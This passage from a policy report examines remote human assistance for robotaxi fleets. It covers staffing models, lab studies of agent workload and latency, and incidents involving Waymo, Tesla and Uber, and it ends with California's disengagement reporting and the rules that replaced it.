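Pooling works well when requests are independent, meaning that one car's need for help doesn't make another's more likely. The highs and lows then largely cancel out, and the typical swing around the average grows only with the square root of the load. Hampshire and colleagues use this to approximate the staff needed:

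agents ≈ load + x × √load

Here x is a safety margin, which is about 3 if almost no car should have to wait. A load of 25 needs 15 spare agents, or 60% extra, while a load of 2,500 needs 150, or 6% extra. Small separate centers lose this advantage. If the 3,000 cars in the first example were split among ten centers that could not help one another, each center would need nine agents, or 90 in total, to make waiting as rare as 41 agents make it in a single pool.

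A large company can use fewer agents per vehicle as it grows without making its cars wait longer, as long as the cars' requests stay independent of one another.

Hampshire and colleagues used this method to estimate that one remote driver could replace about 14,840 human drivers. They assumed that a tenth of American traffic was driverless, that a vehicle needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that each case took ten minutes. The 11,000 miles came from California's disengagement reports for 2018, which are a poor guide to how often cars request remote assistance. Cruise's cars requested help every four to five miles in 2023, more than 2,000 times as often, although a typical answer probably took well under a minute. The method is sound, but the low request rate makes the estimate far too optimistic.

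### When one cause stops many cars

Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls across a road, leading the first car to reach it and the cars behind it to request help at about the same time. They estimated that New York would need 103 remote drivers at the busiest hour if requests were independent, 111 if they were bursty and 122 if they were highly bursty.

Protection against bursts seems to require little here, but the assumed bursts were also small. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, present a related model in which a car that foresees trouble sends its situation to a control center. The center simulates several possible futures and gives each to a different person, so one car creates a batch of tasks. Daw and colleagues note that requests from separate cars in rapid succession may have much the same effect as a batch.

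In the simplest case, where every batch has *n* tasks, the variance of the number of busy agents (the square of its typical swing) is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 times the average. The "highly bursty" case for New York has a variance of four times the average, which corresponds to batches of only seven tasks.

If the 3,000 cars in the first example still make 3,000 requests an hour, but the requests arrive in groups of 20, the average load is still 25 but the typical swing rises from 5 agents to about 16. Allowing a margin of three such swings takes 40 agents when requests are independent and about 74 when they come in groups. By this rough approximation, 70 agents are far more than enough for independent requests but slightly too few when the same number of requests come in groups.

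Daw and colleagues found that staffing needs grow more slowly than the frequency of requests, but in proportion to batch size when batches are large. A manager who treats a batch of 100 as 100 unrelated requests will therefore employ too few people. The manager can't detect this mistake from the hourly average, which is the same whether requests arrive together or separately.

A citywide event can cause an even larger surge. If half of a 3,000-vehicle fleet requests help in the same minute and each answer takes 60 seconds, 70 agents need more than 21 minutes to work through the queue. Waymo faced a surge of this kind during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. If a company doubles its fleet and adds only a few agents, as the square-root rule allows, it will take nearly twice as long to clear a surge of requests from half its cars.

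When several cars need help for the same reason, the company can sometimes reuse one agent's answer. If an agent establishes that a tree has closed a road, the company can send that answer to every car nearby and spare the other agents the same question. This works less well in a power cut, where each car may face a different junction with different traffic.

### Choosing the moments to watch

In these models, a person steps in only when the car requests help, so they offer no protection against errors that the software doesn't detect. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, tested a different trigger. A person would supervise a driverless car whenever it was about to merge and another vehicle could reach the merge point at about the same time, whether or not the car requested help.

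Researchers reconstructed a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points on interstates in three southern California counties. Even with a cautious supervision rule, the counties needed over 99% fewer supervisors than they would with one person in each vehicle. Sharing supervisors across counties reduced the number further, as did programming driverless cars already on the highway to move over for a merging one.

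This idea is attractive because a map and a distance calculation can identify a dangerous moment that the driving software has missed. But the study estimates how many supervisors are needed and doesn't test whether they could prevent a crash. A merge at highway speed leaves a supervisor a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it over a video link. The study's long-run staffing estimates also assume independent arrivals, which can easily fail in heavy traffic.

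Remote driving benefits much less from pooling, since the person has to stay with one vehicle for as long as it needs a driver. In the truck simulation in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), losses grew steeply once there were fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per truck, or more than about 1.7 trucks per driver. That limit is much closer to the three vehicles per safety officer in China's guidelines than to Waymo's 43.

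### Several requests at once

Queueing models assume that an agent takes a certain time per task, while laboratory studies test how people actually cope. The best recent laboratory study on remote assistance is *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, had to guide simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane highway. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. The participant could control only one car at a time while watching a second.

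Participants rated their workload on a 20-point scale:

| Simultaneous requests | Average workload |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.77 |
| 3 | 8.85 |
| 4 | 9.54 |

The step from one car to two was the largest, which fits Olsen and Goodrich's view that switching between robots takes considerable effort. As the number of cars rose, participants also missed more requests, left cars waiting longer and gave less precise steering instructions. Over the same stretch of road, the cars' average distance from the center of the lane was 17% greater with two requests than with one, 34% greater with three and 25% greater with four. Colley and colleagues stopped at four because of pilot tests, although their software could handle seven.

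The way participants gave instructions mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.06 when they chose from paths that the car suggested, 7.95 when they clicked a series of points and 9.74 when they drew the route with a mouse. This supports designs like Motional's, in which the car sends a proposed plan for approval. Such designs depend on the car finding a usable path, which it may be unable to do in the situations that most need a person.

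Handling four requests at once is different from serving four vehicles, since an agent who takes one request at a time from a shared queue may serve dozens of cars without ever handling two at once. The experiment is most relevant to surges, when a company might be tempted to give each agent several cars at once. It suggests that a queue would be safer, at least for cars that have stopped somewhere harmless.

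### Understanding a distant scene

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is around you, what it means and what may happen next. A remote agent has to build it from screens, without the movement and much of the sound that help a driver. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the accepted accounts of automated driving need revising because they leave out remote agents in this position.

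For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the same researchers showed ten people eight videos of driving scenes on four types of road. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and what could happen next. This is a good way to learn what people notice without steering their answers, but results from ten volunteers can't show how often trained agents misread a scene.

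Colley and colleagues describe earlier work in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events. The participants wanted an all-around view and were unsure when the truck could take over again. Operators in another study complained of too much information, so extra screens don't always help.

Some information can reach an agent by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not increase workload. However, the researchers measured awareness by asking participants to rate their own understanding, so someone who had confidently misread a scene would also give a high rating.

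### Delay and remote driving

In 2019 Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulated car remotely with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference, but the 300-millisecond delay clearly worsened driving on difficult tasks such as weaving between traffic cones. People could often tolerate even the longer delay in simple or slow maneuvers.

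Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then tested delay together with poor video. In their simulator, 25 people drove a course with roadworks, pedestrians and a faulty railroad crossing, with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and one of two video qualities. They also drove it once with no added delay and the best video quality.

With the longer delay, participants corrected their steering more often. They had 2.29 times as many crashes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from somewhat fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. The researchers acknowledge that crashes were too rare to test safety properly.

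They also report that heart rate rose with delay and conclude that heart rate reveals strain before drivers notice it. That result needs checking because, in their statistical model, the interval between heartbeats gets longer as heart rate goes up, and the two can't both happen.

Before the researchers added any delay, their simulator already took 413 milliseconds to show a driver the result of turning the wheel, because processing and displaying video takes time. This may be the most useful number in the study. A remote driver has to wait for the signal to travel both ways and for processing at each end, so if a company reports a one-way latency of 150 milliseconds, its drivers may face a delay several times as long. For Tesla's remote driving, the figure to ask for would be the delay between turning the wheel and seeing the result.

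### Attention when little happens

Watching a system that nearly always works poses a different problem, which psychologists call *vigilance decrement*. The longer people watch for a rare event, the less likely they are to notice it. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a study of 40 people on 50-minute drives in a prototype Level 3 car, cites earlier evidence of sleepiness, wandering thoughts and impaired vigilance after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who moved from driving to monitoring became less aware of the road and slower to respond.

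A person can also appear attentive when they are not. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that a driver must press at intervals to show they are awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers learn to do this automatically and can keep it up when their awareness has declined. Asking robotaxi fleet monitors to click a button every few minutes would probably confirm little more than that they were at their desks.

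The best-known failure of a driverless test car happened in March 2018, when an Uber vehicle with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her six seconds earlier, but the software could not confidently identify her, and the safety driver was not watching the road.

Hampshire and colleagues argue that remote staff could have used those seconds. They accept that one remote driver could not have understood the scene and reacted in time. Instead, they propose that a group of people respond in advance to simulations of the next few seconds, so that the car has a set of human decisions ready. They cite laboratory systems that respond in under 0.3 seconds, but acknowledge that these dealt with simple, fully controlled problems. Events on a busy street could unfold in many more ways than a team could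 prepare for.

Agents who only respond to requests avoid the worst of this, since each request gives them something to do. With 3,000 requests an hour shared among 70 people, each would get one about every 84 seconds. But a steady flow of work doesn't guarantee careful answers. If the answer to 999 of every 1,000 prompts about a school bus is "no", an agent may start to expect "no" and miss the one exception, as people tend to do with rare events. None of these experiments tested that, although the Waymo agent in Austin made a similar error.

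### What simulators cannot show

A serious mistake can be too rare to show up in a laboratory experiment and still be common in a fleet. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. Colley's 23 participants handled 30 requests each, or 690 in total, so an experiment of that size would have a 93% chance of producing no dangerous answers. A fleet that makes 3,000 requests an hour would get about seven a day. The ADS might reject most of them, but not necessarily all.

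Conditions in the experiments also differ from those at work. Colley's sessions lasted 80 minutes on average, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed their emergencies close together, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Nobody could get hurt, which may have made participants more careless or calmer than they would be at work. But most participants had far less training than professional agents, so their workload and missed requests probably overstate the difficulty of the job. The experiments are good evidence of which designs are easier to use, but they provide only weak evidence of how safe any design is.

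Companies could measure the error rate directly by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into their agents' normal work. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The agents would be as tired, busy or bored as usual, and a large company could collect more answers in a week than all of these laboratory studies combined.

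## Incidents in which remote help went wrong or ran short

The best evidence of how human help fails on real roads comes from a few incidents that somebody filmed, reported or complained about. They involve three kinds of failure: a person gives a vehicle the wrong answer or command, a company has too few people to answer in time, and a person whose job is to watch the road stops watching it.

### A wrong answer in Austin

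East Oltorf Street in Austin has no divider, so Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a westbound bus stopped there to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

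Up to this point the software had done better than the human drivers, but it then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by another car. Six vehicles passed in all, and none of them hit anyone.

It is unclear why the car needed help. In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) writes for Reuters that the passing cars prompted the request. The NTSB gives a similar order of events but doesn't say that the passing cars caused the request. If Reuters is right, other drivers' illegal passing made the software less confident in a correct reading.

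The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake either. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus, and whether its signals are active. An agent who doubted either point would answer "No". The picture may also have been poor. Strobing lights can look dark in some video frames, although the two extended stop arms should have been visible throughout.

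### Why the software accepted the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. There are two plausible reasons why Waymo's didn't.

The check may mainly cover collisions. Waymo's example of a rejected suggestion is a path that a bicyclist was about to enter. Passing a loading school bus is dangerous even when the car isn't about to hit anything, because a child may run out a second later. If the lane ahead was clear, a check on whether the path was free would have approved the move.

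Or the software may have weighed the answer against its own reading, and the answer won. Suppose the software put the probability that the bus was loading at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the odds become:

4 × (1 ÷ 99) = 0.04

That is a probability of about 4%. The more reliable agents usually are, the more weight the software should give their answers, and the less likely it is to detect their rare mistakes. It could reject a "No" only if it had already put the probability of "Yes" close to 100%, and then consulting an agent would have been largely unnecessary.

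But 4% is still far too high a chance to take beside a school bus. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a minute for nothing, the car should wait unless the probability is below about 0.1%. One "No" isn't enough to get there. Two would be, if the second agent judged independently:

4 × (1 ÷ 99) × (1 ÷ 99) = 0.0004

These numbers are made up, and two agents looking at the same bad picture would tend to make the same mistake. Still, the reasoning holds for a wide range of values. The software should require more evidence for a "no", which lets the car move, because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" delays the car by a minute.

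The car also had a later chance to stop. The bus's stop arms were still out as the car passed, and by then the car's cameras should have had a closer view than the agent had been given. Either the software failed to detect the arms, or the agent's "No" overrode the detection. The second would be more worrying, because better cameras would not fix it.

The NTSB is also investigating a January 14 incident with a bus on a special-needs route and another incident on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the January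 12 incident, and that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles in November 2026.

By the time of that recall, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo said a contributing software problem had let cars drive on after slowing or stopping for a bus. The January 12 incident would look the same on a bus camera. Only the company's records show that a person in Michigan played a part, so the public can't tell how many of the other cases also involved a wrong answer from an agent.

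### Too few people in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They can do this alone, but sometimes they ask a remote agent to confirm the decision first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the December outage, the requests came in faster than the agents could answer them.

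The agents answered late, and the cars waited for them at intersections and in traffic lanes. Nobody has suggested that the answers were wrong. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or longer. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation planning agency, also puts the number of robotaxis at over 1,500. The figure more likely counts stalls, with some cars stalling more than once, since 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. At two minutes or more each, the stalls add up to at least 50 hours.

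Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but there was also roughly one long stall for every five crossings. Some stalls probably had other causes, such as the traffic jam itself, and the counts of stalls and crossings may not cover exactly the same hours. Even so, Waymo's statement that a car "may occasionally" request confirmation is much less accurate for that day than for an ordinary one.

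### How one fire produced so many requests

Waymo cars rarely encounter dark traffic signals on most days. During the power cut, each Waymo crossing the affected area could encounter several on a single trip, and each signal could prompt a request for remote help. The number of requests therefore grew with both the number of cars on the road and the number of dark intersections each car reached. Queueing models miss this kind of surge when they assume that requests are independent.

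The delays then made matters worse, because a car waiting for an agent blocks its lane and traffic builds up behind it. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, and hand signals are harder for software to interpret than traffic lights. The next Waymo to arrive was more likely to request help, and its agent probably needed longer to understand the scene.

Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars before others. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. An agent may correctly tell a car in the middle of the jam that the intersection is safe to cross, even though the car can't reach it.

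The telephone line for emergency crews was also understaffed. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony by the emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, reported in The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo also attributed these delays to the surge in requests. The delays made the shortage of agents more dangerous because the dispatchers were the most likely to know which stalled cars had to move first.

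According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve 63 cars by SFCTA's count, or 62 by Waymo's. Firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two cars themselves. The fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said crews do this when they can't reach Waymo by phone, or when its remote staff can't get the car to move.

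### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologized at a city hearing on March 2, 2026. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on agents in the Philippines in an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, answered that their location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain was probably right, because the distance adds little delay. Jain also said that Waymo can add agents to match demand, but it did not add enough in December.

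Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although Waymo had given Markey both numbers the month before. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said staffing for major incidents had improved but had no figure for how many staff had been added. Cooper would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software.

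Waymo's clearest remedy is to have its cars request help less often. A software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Whether this is wise depends on how often agents who answered a request told the car not to go. If they almost never did, the confirmations caused delay and added little safety. If they held back one car in 50, they prevented about 30 bad decisions in every 1,500 requests, and the update removes that protection unless the software has improved. Waymo should have the data to settle this, but it hasn't published them.

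California gave driverless vehicle companies until July 1, 2026, to ensure that emergency crews could reach a person within 30 seconds. The longest hold in December was 53 minutes. On July 4, San Francisco had another traffic breakdown involving Waymo. KQED reports that Mahmood sent a letter of inquiry about it and that the mayor has asked the state for tighter rules.

### Tesla's remote drivers

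In the Austin and San Francisco incidents, the ADS was still driving the cars. Tesla's remote staff can take over the steering, and an analyst's newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), reports five crashes that happened while they were doing so. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

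In the first two incidents, both in Austin, a safety monitor (a Tesla employee who supervises the ride) was in the car. Both appear in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026), a list of the company's early crash reports. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the third.

| Crash | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver did | Speed |
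|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The ADS would not move forward | Turned left across the street, went up a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor requested help with navigation | Went straight ahead into a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | Drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

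In Houston, the barricade only scraped a fender and a tire. In May 2026 Electrek reported a minor injury in the fence crash. Alvarez's list puts the injury in a different crash that month, in which an SUV hit a Tesla from behind.

All three speeds are within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey. The limit probably kept the crashes mild, but it doesn't help a remote driver see a tree stump in the grass. In both Austin crashes, the car hit something even though the safety monitor must have had a better view than the remote driver. The handover may have left both people unsure who was responsible for watching for obstacles.

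Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, writes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. That is true, but the data consist of crash reports, so they leave out takeovers that went well. As Electrek acknowledges, nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how often Tesla's staff take over.

Remote drivers were in control in 12% of the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported since July 2025. If they take over only as a last resort, as Tesla says, they must have driven far less than 12% of the miles. By this rough comparison, remote driving has very probably led to more crashes per mile than Tesla's software has. Remote drivers took over in places where the software had already failed, so the comparison isn't a fair test of their skill. But it is a good reason to doubt that a stuck car becomes safe once a remote driver takes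 over.

The public could not have learned any of this for almost a year, because Tesla withheld the narratives in its crash reports as confidential business information until May 2026. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla marked the driver as remote. Motorhead found two reports without that mark, which must be the two from Austin.

Tesla also listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in its reports of all five crashes. The federal order covers crashes within 30 seconds of the system's use, so Tesla may have been right to report them. But anyone who relied on that entry alone would blame the software for a person's mistake. Motorhead found no crash described as involving a person driving remotely in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

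### The safety driver in Tempe

The best-documented failure of a human monitor is still the March 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among its completed cases.

In the seconds before the car hit Herzberg, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software disregarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing into the car's path. Once it identified the danger, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving.

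The software did not send the safety driver any questions. Uber expected the driver to notice whatever the software missed and brake. But the driver was looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because the phone distracted them throughout the trip.

The investigators also held Uber responsible. They criticized its assessment of safety risks, its oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. A camera in the car recorded the driver, but Uber's managers rarely reviewed such recordings. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg or objected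 to the driver's use of the phone.

Uber suspended its tests on public roads after the crash. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver's distraction was serious, but it was also predictable, because Uber gave one person a dull job for hours and seldom checked how they did it.

Staff who monitor a whole fleet for stopped cars could fail in a similar way today, as could the people who still supervise test vehicles from inside.

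### Remedies that conflict

More agents would have shortened the wait in San Francisco, where better training would have done little because the car was waiting for anyone to answer. In Austin, an agent was available but gave the wrong answer, so better training might have prevented the error and more agents would not have helped. In Tempe, the person in Uber's test car wasn't looking, even though one person per car is a far more generous staffing ratio than any large robotaxi fleet has today.

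Some of the remedies also conflict with one another. Asking a second agent to confirm a risky answer should reduce mistakes but adds work. If one request in 100 needs a second answer that takes as long as the first, the workload rises by only 1%. During a power cut, however, "is it safe to cross?" may be the most common question, and requiring two answers would nearly double the load when agents are already overwhelmed. Having cars make fewer requests relieves the agents but leaves more decisions to the software. Remote driving can free a stuck car without a crew, but it risks the kind of crash Tesla has had.

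Whether a car should wait for help depends on the situation. A car beside a school bus should stay where it is until someone is sure it is safe to move, but a car in front of an ambulance has to move. If the same agents handle both, someone has to decide which request comes first. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which seems a better response to a surge than answering requests in the order they arrive.

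### Why these cases give no error rate

The error rate of remote agents is a simple fraction:

error rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers

A Waymo agent gave a wrong answer in the Austin incident, but nobody outside the company knows how many answers its agents have given in all. If they had answered 50 prompts about school buses by then, one mistake would be an alarming error rate of 2%. With 50,000 prompts, the rate would be 0.002%, which would be very good for a person doing repetitive work.

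The number of wrong answers is just as uncertain. Koopman notes that so many of the reports come from Austin mainly because its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. In Atlanta, reports depended on somebody seeing a robotaxi pass a bus. Neither a wrong answer about a traffic cone on an empty street nor a dangerous answer that the ADS rejected would probably leave a public record.

The public hears even less about remote help that succeeds. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, where the agent in the school bus case also worked, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The girl reported minor injuries. The agent's help became public only because federal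 investigators were examining the crash.

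## Disengagement reports in California and the measures that replaced them

For more than ten years, California required companies to count the disengagements of their test vehicles and published the results. The counts left out nearly all remote assistance, because the system keeps driving while it receives that help. But they were the only regular public figures on how often these cars needed human intervention, and researchers such as Hampshire and colleagues based estimates on them.

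### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the safety driver to take manual control immediately. In a vehicle without a driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

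A safety driver who took the wheel to park for lunch did not have to report it, but many other cases were less clear. If a driver steered away from a cyclist because the car seemed to be getting too close, it was hard to say whether safety required it, since the car might have moved over by itself half a second later. In practice the company made that judgment, which is why The Robot Report called disengagements "a tricky metric".

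Each annual report covered December 1 to November 30 and was due by January 1. For every disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The company also had to describe the cause in plain language, including any bad weather, roadworks or collision, and state how many miles each vehicle had driven autonomously in each month. The DMV moved to suspend the permit of one company, Pegasus Technology Holdings, after it failed to file for 2023.

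The biggest gap in the reports was that they no longer covered a robotaxi's disengagements once it began carrying paying passengers. The California Legislature's 2024 bill *CA AB3061* would have extended the reports to commercial fleets from July 2025. This change never took effect, and in February 2026 the DMV still described commercial service as exempt.

### The last reports

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the final reporting year, which ended in November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compiled the results for three companies that together drove about half of those miles, in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

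| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro averaged one disengagement every 646 miles. If disengagements happen at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches will have none. The average therefore does not support the headline on these figures, which was that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention.

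Zoox's figure is also less precise than it looks, because it is based on only 20 events. If those events are treated as random and independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, compared with about 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Zoox did better than Waymo, but many other explanations are possible.

The table leaves out most of Waymo's driving. Waymo drove fewer test miles in California in a whole year than it drove in total in a week in early 2026. The tests it still runs with a safety driver may well involve new software, new vehicles or unfamiliar roads.

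Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 and only 562 since 2016, according to CBT News. California's disengagement reports exclude systems below Level 3, as well as testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states, so a company can do a great deal of development without reporting any disengagements.

Even the statewide total of test miles is hard to interpret. It fell from over 9 million to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and then rose above 9 million again. The fall came after Cruise lost its permits in October 2023 and as Waymo did more of its driving under a commercial permit, so it does not mean that driverless cars became half as common in 2024.

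### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. The first company's software is twice as good as the second's on any given road, but the company tests on crowded city streets, which produce ten times as many dangerous errors per mile as the quiet suburban roads the second uses. The first company also tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, while the second tells its drivers to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation.

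| | Cautious company, hard streets | Lax company, easy streets |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that needed a driver | 5 | 1 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 45 | 1 |
| Total disengagements | 50 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 50,000 |

The lax company appears 25 times better, although its software is half as good. The easier streets improve its figure by a factor of ten, and its drivers' patience improves it by a factor of five. Its worse software then halves the figure:

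10 × 5 ÷ 2 = 25

On the same streets as its rival, the lax company would have made ten dangerous errors instead of one.

The result also depends on what each company chooses to report. If the cautious company decided afterward that its 45 precautionary takeovers had not been necessary for safety, it could report only five disengagements. Its miles per disengagement would rise from 2,000 to 20,000 without any change to the software or the driving.

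The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people compared them every year anyway. That gave companies a reason to test on easy roads and to define disengagements narrowly. Rewarding low counts was also dangerous, because safety drivers made their company look worse by being careful. If a driver waits one more second before taking over, the software may recover and the company has one fewer disengagement to report, but at 30 mph the car travels 44 feet in that second.

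Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had led in miles driven and miles per disengagement, but that these same companies were criticizing the data. Other developers complained that the reports were neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). Although this criticism was self-interested, it was correct.

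### Comparing a company with itself

A more modest use of the data is to compare each company only with its own past. Definitions of a disengagement and instructions to drivers probably vary less from year to year within a company than they do between companies, so a large change in a company's disengagement rate may reflect a real change in performance.

Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, its cars would have disengaged about 77 times in 2025, but they disengaged 244 times, a difference far too large to be chance. A regulator should ask what changed. The software may have become worse, but a new vehicle or harder routes could also have lowered the average. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid.

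Long-term trends in miles per disengagement can be badly misleading. In 2020, Waymo averaged 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise 28,520, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Waymo's 2025 figure is about a third lower than in 2020, even though the company has grown from a small service to one that completes more than a million driverless trips a month in California. Its software has almost certainly improved a great deal, but the work it gives its test cars has changed.

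Trends in a company's disengagement rate are informative, mainly over short periods when it keeps testing the same thing. The causes described in the reports may be more useful than the averages, since a run of disengagements at roadworks points to a problem engineers can fix.

There was also a practical case for keeping the reports, since a poor measure that every company has to publish can still be better than press releases. Disengagements happen often enough to count, whereas deaths are so rare that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving or more, according to a RAND Corporation report quoted by Consumer Watchdog. In 2020, the California figures were the only standardized public measure of the technology in the country, as Claims Journal noted.

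### What companies must report now

The rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, abolished disengagement reports and introduced several new ones. A California State Assembly committee paper, California State Assembly (2026), calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. What a company must report depends on its permit:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
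|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, for Level 3 |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Only when applying for a permit |

Collision reports were due immediately. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

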